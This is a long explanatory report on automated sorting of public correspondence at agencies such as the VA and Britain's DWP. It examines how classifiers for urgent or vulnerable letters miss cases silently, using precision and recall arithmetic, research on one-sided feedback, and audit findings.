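# Automated routing of public correspondence and the harms of silent misclassification

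## How agencies sort incoming letters and claims, and how sorting goes wrong

Government agencies receive millions of letters, emails, forms and claims, and someone has to decide where each one goes before anyone can answer it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) received more than nine million packets of mail in 2025, according to its inspector general's *Review of VBA's Unidentifiable Mail Certification Process* (VA OIG, 2026). Britain's tax authority, HMRC, gets about nine million letters a year and has 901 teams to which a letter might belong, according to *Civil Service Data Challenge finalists* (CDDO, 2023), a government blog post in which HMRC staff pitched a sorting algorithm. MPs and peers alone sent the British government 181,927 pieces of correspondence in 2025, and Watts (2026), in *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose*, thinks the volume could rise now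 that AI makes drafting a letter almost effortless.

Routing means sending an incoming item to a team, a queue or another body. Triage means sorting items by urgency or expected difficulty, so that staff handle some before others. Clerks used to do both by reading the items. Many agencies now give part of the work to a classifier, a program that assigns each item to one of several fixed categories. Sorting does not settle whether a person gets a benefit or a visa, and agencies tend to describe it as administration. But if a claim never reaches the people who decide claims, the result is much the same as a refusal, except that the claimant gets no refusal letter.

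### From envelope to caseworker

A claimant might write by hand to Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to say that she has moved house, and mention near the end that she has no money for food. The transparency record for DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, in the UK government's public register of algorithmic tools, describes how her letter would be handled. A mail unit scans it. Software checks that the file is usable, converts the image to text, including handwriting, and removes personal data. A classifier then checks the text for signs that the writer is vulnerable. If it finds any, the letter goes on a daily list for trained staff. Otherwise, the system attaches a topic label such as "change of address", and staff pass the letter to the team for the relevant benefit, where a caseworker opens it and acts on it.

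Things can go wrong before any classifier runs. Paper documents wait when scanning systems are down, and FedScoop reported in 2026 that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had no working scanning system for business paper returns throughout its most recent filing season. A working scanner can still produce a faint image. DWP says image quality matters, though it considers its own scans good enough. The software that converts scans to text may then misread an important word in a handwritten letter. Misspellings cause similar problems even in typed text, and *Urgent Journal Messages*, DWP's record for a tool that flags messages in online benefit accounts, lists them as a risk.

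Agencies also have to work out whose letter it is. At the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the part of VA that pays benefits, software tries to match each packet to a claimant's electronic folder. Packets it cannot match go to contractors, and those the contractors cannot match go to VBA's own staff. Nearly 69,000 packets reached the staff in 2025. They certified 20,750 of these as unidentifiable, which means the packets are not used in any claim.

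The letter is then labelled and placed in a queue. A wrong label sends it to the wrong team, but even a correctly labelled letter can be delayed. VBA uses a national queue with ranking rules to distribute claims among its offices, and auditors found 10,541 claims at least a year old that were still undistributed on 1 August 2022, according to OrangeSlices AI's *Delays occurred in some veterans benefits claims while awaiting decision*. Over 99% of them needed specialised teams for herbicide-related claims, and managers had limited the staffing of those teams. The system had apparently identified the claims correctly, but the teams had too little capacity to take them.

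In the last step, a person may act on the letter, send it elsewhere, or trust the label and read no further. The label "change of address" would be accurate for the invented letter, but a caseworker in a hurry could update the address, close the work item (the unit of work in the agency's system) and never read the sentence about food.

### Name a team, raise a flag, rank, or close

The effect of a mistake depends a good deal on what the sorting system produces. When it names the wrong topic or team, the letter goes to someone who can usually tell that it doesn't belong there and forwards it. The HMRC staff described letters that sat in the wrong queue for some time before being forwarded. The sender has to wait, and for longer if the second team is also wrong, but someone usually notices the error.

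Flagging urgent letters can go wrong in two ways. A false flag marks an ordinary letter as urgent and wastes a few minutes of a caseworker's time. A missed case is an urgent letter that doesn't get a flag, so its sender has to wait in the ordinary queue.

Mistakes in ranking are harder to identify because an item's place depends on everything else in the pile, so no single placement may look wrong. If a team clears 90 items for every 100 that arrive and always takes the highest-ranked first, the bottom tenth never gets any attention, even if its scores are only slightly lower, unless the rules also give weight to waiting time.

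A misclassified item has the fewest chances of being corrected when it is closed without action, because no later reader has a reason to open it. The UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) runs a model named "No Response Required" on its public inbox. According to FCDO's *Correspondence Triage*, the model picks out emails that are offensive or ask no policy question. FCDO says that staff still review every email after triage, and this review is the only safeguard against a wrongly marked email going unanswered.

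The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, fully automated one narrow task. ICO's *Registration Inbox AI* (2022) describes a classifier that processed about 23,000 emails a month. When its confidence that the sender wanted to change an address was at least 80%, it replied with a link to an online form, without staff involvement. The 80% is a threshold, the score at which a classifier raises a flag or, here, sends a reply. ICO saw no need for review or appeal "as no decision is being made". That seems reasonable for address changes, since someone who gets the wrong link can write again, but it would be a poor argument for an inbox that receives claims with deadlines.

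### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 letters arrive in a week and 20 of them come from people who need help at once. A classifier flags 50 letters as urgent, 15 of them correctly.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 15 (correct flags) | 35 (false flags) | 50 |
| **Not flagged** | 5 (missed cases) | 945 (correctly left alone) | 950 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

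Prevalence is the share of all letters that are urgent, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged letters that are urgent, here 15 out of 50, or 30%. Recall is the share of urgent letters that were flagged, here 15 out of 20, or 75%.

Overall accuracy is the share of all letters that the classifier treated correctly, here 960 out of 1,000, or 96%. A program that flagged nothing would score 98%, because it would be right about the 980 ordinary letters. An agency choosing on accuracy alone would therefore replace a tool that finds three in four urgent letters with one that finds none. ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) makes the same point with a filter that labels every email as spam. If 90% of the email in an inbox is spam, the filter is 90% accurate, but no genuine message gets through.

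Precision usually falls as recall rises. If the agency lowers the threshold so that the classifier flags 120 letters and catches 18 of the 20, recall rises to 90% while precision falls to 15%. The agency has to use its own judgment to weigh the harm of a missed letter against the few minutes a caseworker spends on each letter flagged by mistake.

Precision also depends on prevalence, even when the classifier itself does not change:

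precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-flag rate × (1 − prevalence))

The false-flag rate is the share of ordinary letters that get flagged, 35 out of 980 in the example. If that rate and the 75% recall stay the same but only 4 letters in 1,000 are urgent, precision drops from 30% to about 8%. Low precision therefore does not by itself mean a tool is bad. In 2024, DWP published a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7% for its urgent-message flags, which means staff open six or seven flagged messages to find one that is urgent. DWP said low precision is to be expected with such a rare outcome.

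### Why missed letters stay hidden

Someone opens each of the 35 falsely flagged letters, finds an ordinary query and removes the flag. The five missed letters sit unmarked among 945 others, and a person drawing from that pile at random would read 190 letters, on average, for each urgent one. The agency therefore learns the classifier's precision through routine work. To measure recall, it must also estimate the number of missed letters, which requires someone to read a sample of the mail the classifier did not flag.

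Computer scientists call learning from this one-sided feedback "apple tasting." *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) models a learner that must taste or discard each apple in a sequence. The learner is penalized for tasting a rotten apple or discarding a good one, but it finds out which kind an apple was only by tasting it. Spam filters also get one-sided feedback, since people often do not check what the filter threw out.

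The theory also shows how missing feedback adds to a sorter's mistakes. Suppose exactly one kind of letter is urgent, out of an unlimited number of kinds, and the sorter does not know which. A sorter who hears the truth about every letter can treat them all as ordinary until one turns out to be urgent, and so makes only one mistake. A sorter who hears the truth only about flagged letters would not find out about that mistake, and can learn only by flagging some letters that are probably ordinary. Raman and colleagues proved that in problems of this sort the unavoidable number of mistakes grows, in the worst case, in proportion to the square root of the number of items. For 10,000 letters the square root is 100, compared with a single mistake under full feedback. The difference arises because the urgent kind is rare. If every kind but one were urgent, a sorter could flag everything and make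 only one mistake, even with feedback only on flagged letters.

Letting the sorter choose what to examine does not always help either. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that picks which item to examine next, much as a company picks applicants to interview. For some problems, the square-root growth in mistakes remains. Mailrooms have an advantage over this model because staff often do read the unflagged mail eventually. However, they learn the correct classification late and may not record it.

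An agency that checks only flagged letters will also overrate its classifier. In the example, it would know of only 15 urgent letters, all of them flagged, and would calculate a recall of 100%. Medicine has the same problem, called verification bias, when only some patients get the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983, and cites a 2023 study by Corbin and others in which evaluating a model only on patients with known outcomes could substantially distort estimates of its performance.

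Silent misclassification is a sorting error that neither the person affected nor the agency notices through the normal process. The test is whether the sender or the caseworker knows about the error, or any statistic records it. Any one of these may be enough to get the letter routed correctly. If none applies, the error can last for years.

In one of the VA cases, the delay lasted nearly seven years. A Vietnam-era veteran applied in February 2019 for compensation for a back condition, high blood pressure and diabetes. VBA wrote to ask him for proof of service, although its staff could have identified him by looking up his treatment records. An employee, a supervisor and a records management officer each certified the packet as unidentifiable. The veteran could suspect a problem from the request for proof, but he could not tell from it that staff had set his claim aside. No caseworker had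 the claim, so none could notice that it was late. VBA counted the packets it certified as unidentifiable, but not how many it certified wrongly. None of the 208 quality reviews of mail processing in fiscal year 2025 examined unidentifiable mail, although 135 carried the work code for such mail because staff had used that code for unrelated tasks. The claim came to light when VA OIG told VBA about it in November 2025. VBA decided it the following March and found that it owed the veteran nothing more.

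A sender who tries again can make the original error harder to detect. Another veteran applied for compensation for prostate cancer in June 2023. His packet contained his social security number and date of birth, but eight days later staff certified it as unidentifiable. He applied again in February 2024. VBA granted that claim in full but dated it from February, which left him about $34,782 short. The second application presumably looked like a first one to whoever handled it, and the file showed a prompt and generous decision.

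### The human baseline

Software had failed to match both of those packets, but people certified them as unidentifiable, so an account of automated sorting should start with how well people sort. Manual sorting is slow. Before DWP had its message classifier, staff took over 24 hours to flag urgent messages. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, found that the IRS still had a larger backlog of taxpayers' letters at the end of fiscal year 2025 than before the pandemic. The HMRC team wanted to train its algorithm on more than 60 million archived letters, treating the team that finally resolved each query as the right answer, so that new post would go to the right team first time. This is sensible, but a letter that the wrong team closed would enter the archive as a correct example.

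People also make many mistakes. VA OIG examined 269 packets that VBA staff had certified as unidentifiable and estimated that about 21% of all such packets, some 35,100 out of more than 164,000, contained enough information to identify the claimant. About 3,800 held claim forms that could have led to new or higher benefits. Some staff had no phone to call claimants, or no access to the records system they were supposed to search, and one supervisor admitted certifying steps that had never happened. The 21% applies only to the hard cases that software and contractors had already failed to place. If the same rate held in 2025, it would amount to roughly 4,400 packets out of nine million, or one in 2,000.

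The largest failure on record here occurred without a classifier, at NHS Shared Business Services, a company half-owned by the British health department and contracted to redirect medical letters that had gone to the wrong doctor. The National Audit Office's *Investigation: clinical correspondence handling at NHS Shared Business Services* (2017) reports that the company inherited a backlog of 8,146 items in 2011 and let it grow to 435,000 by March 2016. The eventual count was just under 709,000. Managers had known of the risk to patients since January 2014, and the chief executive said staff regarded the work as "just filing". By May 2017 reviewers had found 1,788 cases of potential harm but had not confirmed any actual harm. A few months later the health service disclosed another 162,000 items, which doctors had wrongly sent to the contractor Capita. Capita's contract did not require it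 to forward them, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into clinical correspondence handling in the NHS*.

An imperfect classifier may well be an improvement on existing sorting. The Independent reported that the UK Treasury's email-sorting tool was about 70% accurate in tests, and that officials called this "as good or better than existing processes". If they are right, people sorted no more than about 70% of the Treasury's emails correctly. But a single accuracy figure is not enough to judge software or to compare it with people. A comparison should test both on the same letters and count false flags and missed cases separately. It should also examine which letters are missorted, because a classifier that cannot cope with a certain kind of handwriting or spelling will fail the same people every time they write, whereas a tired clerk misses different letters on different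 days.

Often nobody has figures on how well people sort mail. None of the NHS Shared Business Services contracts included a performance indicator for redirecting letters, and VBA had certified unidentifiable mail for years before its inspector general sampled it.

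## Britain's scanner for letters from benefit claimants

DWP uses the word "whitemail" for post that it has no automatic rules for handling, which is nearly everything that does not arrive on one of its own forms. Anna Dent's *DWP AI* explains that the name comes from the envelopes, which tend to be white for letters from individuals and brown for letters from companies. The department gets about eight million such items a year, according to undated slides by Lianne Anderton, delivery lead at the DWP Garage, the unit that built software to sort them. The Garage is a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, which supplied most of the developers.

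Many of these letters report something routine, such as a new bank account. Others come from people who are suicidal or have run out of money, and DWP used to need weeks to find those letters. DWP (2024) said in a minister's letter to three members of the House of Lords that this now takes a day. The Big Issue quoted Mel Stride, then the work and pensions secretary, as saying that the technology "massively outperforms human beings". He may be right about speed, but DWP has published no accuracy figures for either the software or the staff.

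### What happens to a letter

When a claimant writes that she has moved house and has no money for food, the system scans her letter, converts it to text and then redacts her personal data. DWP says the redaction also removes protected characteristics, the legal term for traits such as age, race and disability. It almost certainly doesn't remove all of them, because Anderton's slides show the scanner listing "Disabilities" as a topic it found in a letter. Presumably the software removes details such as names and addresses and leaves the rest. DWP gives no error rate for redaction, but a program that deleted too much could remove the words that show someone needs help.

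The Vulnerability Scanner, the first of two tools, then checks the text for eight kinds of vulnerability, including financial hardship, domestic abuse, and suicide and self-harm. The daily list of flagged letters gives each letter's document number and theme but no name. An analytics team assesses the list and passes cases to the relevant benefit team or to specialist support, where staff can view the scanned letter and decide whether to step in.

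The second tool, Whitemail Insights, assigns one of nine topic labels to each letter that the scanner does not flag. But elsewhere in its transparency record, DWP says that every letter gets a topic label, so it is unclear whether flagged letters get one.

The eight categories are narrower than DWP's own definition of vulnerability. The minister Stephen Timms (2025) told MPs that the department "does not use a prescribed list" because it wants a definition flexible enough to cover whatever makes it hard for someone to use its services safely. A caseworker can apply such a definition, but the scanner can flag only the eight categories, so it will miss anyone whose trouble falls outside them, even if the software works perfectly.

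### Sorting without examples

DWP considered simpler methods, such as searching for set words and phrases, but chose BART-large-MNLI, a model from Facebook's AI laboratory with about 406 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Developers usually train a classifier on many items that people have already labelled, but BART-large-MNLI can classify text without them. This is called zero-shot classification, and it suits a department that would rather not use thousands of distressing private letters as training material.

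The method goes back to *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (Yin, Hay and Roth, 2019), which treated sorting as textual entailment, meaning whether one text follows from another. Developers first train a model on pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. For example, the premise "a man is asleep on a bench" entails that a man is resting, contradicts the hypothesis that he is running, and is neutral on whether he is married. After training, the model can score new pairs. To sort a letter, the developers use the letter as the premise and turn each category into a hypothesis, such as "this text is about sports" or "the people there need shelter".

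Suppose the claimant's letter reads as follows after redaction: "I have moved in with my sister at [removed]. My money has not come since the 3rd and there is nothing in for the children's tea." DWP has not published its hypotheses or thresholds, so the ones here are invented. For the hypothesis "the writer is in financial hardship", the model might produce a raw score of 1.2 for entailment and 0.3 for contradiction. The usual procedure drops the neutral score and turns the other two into a number between 0 and 1:

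score = e^1.2 ÷ (e^1.2 + e^0.3) ≈ 0.71

The software repeats this for the other seven kinds of vulnerability. The letter goes on the daily list if the threshold for financial hardship is 0.6. If the threshold is 0.8, it goes to Whitemail Insights, where "change of address" would probably score highest of the nine topics, and nothing attached to the letter would mention food.

Anderton's slides show the scanner's advantage over a keyword search, though only on an easy case. The example is an AI-written letter that thanks DWP at length for its work on homelessness. The scanner identified homelessness as the topic but correctly did not flag the writer as vulnerable. A rule that looked for the word "homelessness" would have flagged the writer.

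Harder cases depend on how someone words the categories. Yin and colleagues tested this on texts about emergencies, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A classifier with 30% precision and 75% recall, for instance, has an F1 of 0.43. Yin and colleagues' combined models scored 0.38 when the hypotheses used the plain names of the categories, but only 0.14 when they used dictionary definitions. Concrete needs such as water, shelter and food were among the easier categories, and abstract ones such as "infrastructure" were among the hardest. The models were also poor at emotions. One test item described a brother who was very late home from work, and the right answer was fear, a word the text never used. If DWP's model has similar weaknesses, it should do better with a writer who has no food than with one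 who hints at suicide.

The model is also dated. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compared 38 models on 22 public sets of English texts, using an F1 score that weights every category equally, however rare. BART-large-MNLI scored 0.84 on sentiment, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, but 0.37 on topics and 0.51 overall. The best model scored 0.72 overall, and one of the better small ones 0.62. The comparison included no model above 12 billion parameters, which leaves out today's strongest. These scores don't measure the accuracy of DWP's scanner, because the test texts were news items, reviews and posts, and DWP tuned its labels and thresholds for letters. On this evidence, though, DWP could probably now get a better model without spending much more on computing.

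### Long letters

BART-large accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, so the limit is roughly 750 English words, including the hypothesis. A one-page letter fits easily, but a long handwritten letter, or a short one with a medical report scanned behind it, may exceed the limit.

DWP does not say what happens to text beyond the limit. Software that runs such models often cuts it off, and if DWP's does, a plea on the last page would never reach the model. Developers can avoid this by splitting a letter into parts and scoring each one, but each extra part adds another chance of a false flag, and sentences that depend on each other for their meaning may end up in different parts. Even letters within the limit are longer than most texts researchers have tested. In Aarab's benchmark, average text length ranged from 8 tokens in one dataset to 293 in another.

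### Fifteen synthetic letters per theme

DWP's developers tested the model on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples, and two real letters with the personal details removed. They used this material both to choose the thresholds and the synonyms for each label and to measure performance. DWP says they made sure the model got through the test set "without failure".

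A perfect score on 15 letters is weak evidence. A classifier that misses 18% of the letters on a theme still has about a 5% chance of catching 15 out of 15, so even a random sample of 15 real letters could not have ruled out a miss rate of nearly one in five by the usual statistical standard. The letters used to test the Vulnerability Scanner were not a random sample of real ones. The developers generated them from dummy letters supplied by DWP's specialists in vulnerable claimants, then adjusted the labels and thresholds on the same material. The specialists know what such letters look like, and synthetic data protects privacy, but an invented letter about financial hardship is probably more clearly about that theme than most real ones.

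Once the tool was handling real post, staff reviewed its outputs by hand every day and adjusted the thresholds further. DWP does not say whether they read only the daily list of flagged letters or also checked topic labels against the letters. Reading the list alone could not have revealed missed letters, but checking labels would have meant reading some unflagged mail, which might have turned up a missed case. The only improvement DWP reports is in precision, which is consistent with staff reading only the list, and the changes that produced it may have lowered recall.

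DWP says it used precision, recall and F1 in its evaluation, but it has not published the results, although it has done so for its urgent-message flags. It also deletes the data used for classification afterwards, so anyone looking for missed letters later would have to start again from the scanned images. At 25,000 documents a day, a scanner that overlooked one in 1,000 would miss 25 a day.

In the record's risks section, DWP writes that "no key risk was identified at any stage". It lists a data protection assessment, an equality analysis and a review involving the Government Internal Audit Agency, so people did examine the tool. The conclusion is still strange, because the software is meant to find people in danger and the obvious risk is that it will miss some of them.

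### Whose letters the software may misread

Nobody appears to have published a test of how the scanner's performance varies by type of writer. Research on other systems gives some idea of who might fare worst.

Handwriting software reads some people's writing more accurately than others'. *BullingerDB* (2026) covers the correspondence of Heinrich Bullinger, a sixteenth-century Swiss church reformer, and tests recognition models on both frequent and rare writers in the collection. Every model made more errors on the rare writers, and larger models did not close the gap. For three of the rare writers, the software got at least half of the characters wrong. Modern English is easier to read than sixteenth-century script, but nearly every claimant is also a rare writer among the letters that DWP's software processes.

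Published error rates can also make such software look more accurate than it is. *Show, don't tell* (2026), a study of automatic feedback on handwritten work, counted errors only in words that the program had detected, and acknowledges that this probably understates the true rate. A faint line that the program skips entirely adds no errors to such a count. DWP says that its conversion works "with high precision" but gives no figure and does not say whether it checked for skipped words.

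The text classifier may then add errors of its own. The clearest evidence comes from a different kind of classifier, AI-text detectors. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Liang and others in which detectors systematically mislabelled non-native speakers' English as machine-written, and a 2026 study by Stowe and others in which learners' essays received that label more often across sixteen systems. In *BAID* (2025), a detector named Desklib had a recall of 65% on human-written texts by American Indian writers and 86% on those by white writers, but it did about equally well whether or not the writer was economically disadvantaged.

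The results may not carry over to DWP's model, because a detector reacts to style and the model is supposed to react to meaning. But the model can infer meaning only from wording. In much of Britain "tea" is the evening meal, and a model that treated it as a drink would score the claimant's letter lower for hardship. Someone with little English might write only "no money come, children hungry", which a person would understand but which is unlike the polished sentences in most training data. BART's training text was English, and DWP does not mention letters in Welsh or any other language.

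These disadvantages are likely to fall on the same people. Amnesty International UK quotes a benefit claimant who called himself "quite illiterate" and could not open the letters sent to his phone. People in his position depend on phone calls and paper. When they do write, their letters are probably among the hardest for software to read, and some of these claimants are the people the scanner is meant to find.

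### Does a missed letter leave anyone worse off?

DWP answers that the scanner only adds a check. When an MP asked how effective it was, the minister Andrew Western (2025), in *Department for Work and Pensions*, gave no figures but replied that it "complements existing systems" and that its good effect on "customer experience" had led to wide adoption. DWP says in its record that the existing casework continues and that staff must still assess each letter individually. On this account, a woman whose letter the scanner misses is no worse off than she would have been in 2022, because she would have waited for weeks then too, although other people now get help within a day.

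This is a good argument, and it would justify running even a mediocre scanner, provided staff still read unflagged letters as carefully and as soon as they did before. But DWP lists less time spent sorting mail by hand among the tools' benefits, which suggests that people now read less of it at the start. Caseworkers who know that software has checked every letter for signs of distress may also be reassured by the absence of a flag. DWP could settle the matter by publishing how long unflagged letters waited before and after it introduced the scanner in 2023.

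DWP wrote "N/A" under "Appeals and review" because the scanner's output does not affect anyone's award. But someone the scanner misses loses early help, which may matter more than the amount of a payment, and has no way to ask for a review.

A claimant would have to know the scanner exists before she could ask about it. In January 2025 the Guardian reported that DWP did not tell claimants about it. *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025) repeats the central finding, a statement in DWP's internal data protection impact assessment that people whose letters the tool scans "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". Meagan Levin of Turn2us, a charity for people in financial difficulty, called it "deeply troubling" to process medical and financial details without claimants' knowledge and consent.

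DWP has some reason to keep the details secret. If people learned which phrases raise a flag, some would put them in routine letters, and the daily list would fill up with cases that could wait. But DWP could tell claimants that software scans their post, and give them a number to call in an emergency, without revealing the phrases.

### Disclosure and developments in 2026

The government made transparency records compulsory for its departments in February 2024. DWP published its first a year later, for another tool, and refused a request for a list of the tools that still needed one. ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2025) ordered DWP to hand over the list, on the ground that the public had a right to scrutinise tools already in use or close to it. DWP published the whitemail record two months later, in November 2025, and had not updated it by March 2026. The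 department has also resisted publishing data protection assessments for other systems, arguing in the 2026 tribunal case *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (The National Archives) that the detail in them would help criminals.

Parliament has also pressed DWP on how it treats vulnerable people in general. The Work and Pensions Committee, the MPs who oversee the department, called its safeguarding "deficient" and proposed a legal duty to protect vulnerable claimants (Local Government Lawyer, *Select committee calls for statutory duty on DWP to safeguard vulnerable claimants*). In February 2026 the committee's chair, Debbie Abrahams, told DWP's most senior official that its culture change was "incremental and too slow" (Markson, 2026, *Culture change at DWP too slow, committee chair warns*). A follow-up inquiry began in June (Work and Pensions Committee, 2026, *Oral evidence transcript*).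 In evidence published by UK Parliament, DWP told the MPs that it had trained staff widely in safeguarding and had begun to publish lessons from its internal process reviews.

Those reviews are one of the few ways a missed letter might come to light. DWP can hold one after a claimant has died or suffered serious harm, but only if a member of staff refers the case. There must also be some suggestion that DWP's actions or omissions played a part, unless an inquest or an outside safeguarding review involves the department. Timms told the committee that staff referred 75 cases in 2023–24 and that 22 did not meet the criteria, most often because nobody had suggested that DWP was at fault and the facts were not known. If the scanner missed a letter and nobody has read it since, nobody can suggest that DWP should have acted on it.

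## Urgent flags on Universal Credit messages

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, can exchange messages with the staff who handle their claim through a journal in their online account, so they seldom need to send DWP a letter. DWP's *Journal messaging*, a guide for those staff, lists preventing phone calls among the journal's purposes, so many claimants usually use the journal to report that something has gone wrong. Claimants can write at any hour, but staff reply only in office hours.

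Before sending a message, the claimant picks a category, which determines who receives it. Messages about payments go to a case manager and messages about appointments go to a work coach. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model on about two million messages a month to check the text for signs that someone may come to harm. Flagged messages appear in red on the case manager's dashboard, and the case manager decides what to do. Specialist staff used to add these flags by hand.

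DWP says the tool covers messages to case managers, but does not say whether it also checks messages to work coaches. According to the staff guidance, however, any worrying message "should automatically flag as urgent".

### How the model scores a message

The model starts with regular expressions, which are search patterns that can match several versions of a phrase. One pattern might find "can't cope", "cant cope" and "cannot cope". Each pattern has a weight, which the model learned from old messages that staff had or had not flagged, whereas the scanner for letters needed no labelled examples. A logistic regression adds up the weights of the patterns it finds and turns the total into a probability:

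total = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

Each x is 1 if the message contains that pattern and 0 otherwise, and each w is the pattern's weight. The starting value, b, is well below zero because few messages are urgent. The software flags the message if the probability is above a threshold.

Suppose the claimant who moved in with her sister writes in her journal: "My money hasn't come and there's nothing left. I can't feed the kids and I can't cope." DWP has not published its patterns, weights or threshold, so the numbers here are invented. Let b be −5.5, and let the weights be 1.4 for "nothing left", 0.9 for "can't feed" and 2.0 for "can't cope". The total is −1.2:

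probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.2) ≈ 0.23

With a threshold of 0.05, her message turns red. The real threshold is probably low too. Precision was 15.3% in 2024. If the model's probabilities are right on average, this equals the average probability among flagged messages, so the threshold must be below 15.3%.

If she types "cant cop" by mistake, the third pattern doesn't match, so the total drops to −3.2, the probability drops to about 0.04, and the message isn't flagged. Developers can write patterns for common misspellings, but DWP's team removed very rare words and phrases from the training data, so an unusual misspelling would probably have no weight. The team also removed "stop words", very common words that mean little by themselves. Standard lists of these often include "no" and "not". If DWP's list did, the model may not distinguish "no food" from "food".

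The model uses only the text of the message. DWP says that this limits the sensitive information it processes but may make some predictions inaccurate. For example, "Please ring me about what I said on Tuesday" could be routine or desperate, depending on what the claimant said. DWP considered large language models, which are much better at recognising distress in unexpected wording, but does not currently use them. One advantage of the simpler model is that anyone with access to its weights can see exactly why it flagged a message.

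### The 2024 figures as counts

With a recall of 79.7%, the model flags 797 of every 1,000 truly urgent messages and misses 203. At a precision of 15.3%, it also raises about 4,400 false flags, for a total of about 5,200.

Turning this into a monthly figure requires the share of messages that are urgent, which DWP has not published. I assume it is 1%. The training data does not support this assumption, even though it contained 53,635 urgent messages and 5,354,268 others. The others were a random sample, and a ratio so close to one in 100 looks like the developers' choice.

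If 1% of the two million monthly messages are urgent, that makes 20,000 urgent messages a month. The model flags about 104,000 messages, about 16,000 correctly and 88,000 wrongly, and misses 4,060 urgent ones. If 2% were urgent and the model's precision and recall stayed the same, the numbers of urgent messages, correct flags, false flags and misses would all double.

DWP could replace the assumption with a count, because the number of missed messages also follows from the number of flags:

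missed = flags × precision × (1 − recall) ÷ recall

This is about 39 missed messages for every 1,000 flags. DWP presumably knows how many flags the model raises each month but has not published the number.

### Moving the threshold

DWP has published results for only one threshold. The table estimates the results for two others, again with 1% of messages urgent. It assumes that the scores for urgent and ordinary messages each follow a bell curve, and that the two curves are equally wide. Real scores will not fit these curves exactly, but the direction of the changes would be the same.

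| Threshold | Flags a month | False flags | Missed messages | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 35,000 | 23,000 | 8,000 | 60% | 35% | 98.5% |
| As in 2024 | 104,000 | 88,000 | 4,060 | 79.7% | 15.3% | 95.4% |
| Lower | 227,000 | 209,000 | 2,000 | 90% | 8% | 89.4% |

Going from the 2024 threshold to the lower one would find about 2,060 more urgent messages a month and add about 121,000 false flags, or 59 for each extra urgent message found. DWP says that staff review every message anyway. If so, a false flag mainly changes the order in which they read them. A case manager with 100 messages would see about 11 in red instead of five. Urgent messages would wait behind more falsely flagged ones, and staff might stop taking the colour seriously, but neither seems obviously worse than missing the extra 2,060 urgent messages.

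DWP monitors the model's accuracy and precision on a dashboard and can retrain it if either becomes unacceptable, but does not mention monitoring recall. In the table, accuracy and precision both improve as the threshold rises, while the number of missed messages doubles. A team that watched only accuracy and precision could make the tool worse at finding people in danger and think it had improved.

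A sudden rush of messages could also overload staff, even if the threshold stayed the same. DWP's *Use of journal for broadcast communication*, an internal paper on sending one message to every claimant, warned that difficult news could strain the processes for spotting people at risk. If 200,000 people replied in a day and the model wrongly flagged ordinary messages at the same rate as in the 2024 row, staff would get about 9,000 false flags, three times the usual daily number.

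### Urgent messages that the training data recorded as ordinary

DWP held back a fifth of its data for testing, including some 10,700 urgent messages, a far larger test than the letter scanner had. But the labels are a weakness, because the specialist staff whose flags the model learned from had flagged only messages containing particular keywords. DWP acknowledges that some urgent messages without those keywords may count as non-urgent in the data. A message saying "you won't have to deal with me much longer", for example, might contain none of the keywords. If it was labelled non-urgent, the test would count the model as correct for ignoring it and wrong for flagging it.

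A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let s be the share of truly urgent messages that the old process could find, and let r be the model's recall on the rest. Of 1,000 urgent messages, 1,000 × s contain a keyword, and the model flags 79.7% of these. The other 1,000 × (1 − s) contain none, and the model flags a share r of them. Adding the two groups and dividing by 1,000 gives:

true recall = 0.797s + r(1 − s)

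If the old process could find 70% of urgent messages and the model catches 30% of the rest, true recall is 0.797 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or about 65%. With 20,000 urgent messages a month, the model would then miss about 7,000 rather than 4,060. Precision would be about 18%, slightly better than the published figure, because some messages counted as false flags would in fact be urgent.

Nobody has published s or r. But r is probably well below 79.7%, because the model learned from its training data to treat urgent messages without keywords as ordinary. It is probably above zero, since some of those messages share other phrases with the ones staff flagged.

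The formula assumes that DWP calculated the 2024 recall from the old keyword-based flags, and that staff had flagged every urgent message with a keyword. DWP does not say which labels it used. It may have used corrections from case managers, who can remove a false flag or add a missing one. An urgent message that the model missed would then count as missed only if a case manager added a flag, and case managers have little reason to flag a message they have just dealt with. Nearly all the unlabelled urgent messages would therefore be ones the model had missed, so r would be close to zero and true recall would be even lower for the same s.

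In the same example, the staff whom the model replaced would have flagged 70% of urgent messages, after a day or more, while the model flags 65% at once. The model finds more urgent messages than they did only if r(1 − s) is greater than 0.203s, which here means an r above 47%. Its speed may well justify the lower rate, since a day can be too long to wait when a message warns of suicide. However, some claimants' messages that the staff would have flagged now get no flag.

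### Do missed messages get an answer anyway?

DWP argues that staff will use "business as usual processes" to answer any message the model misses. PublicTechnology, a trade news site, also reported that case managers read every message, whether or not the model flags it. A missing flag does little harm if they answer within a few hours, but if they take a week, the claimant may have gone without food for most of it. Flagged messages also go ahead of unflagged ones, so a claimant whose message is missed may wait longer than if there were no flags.

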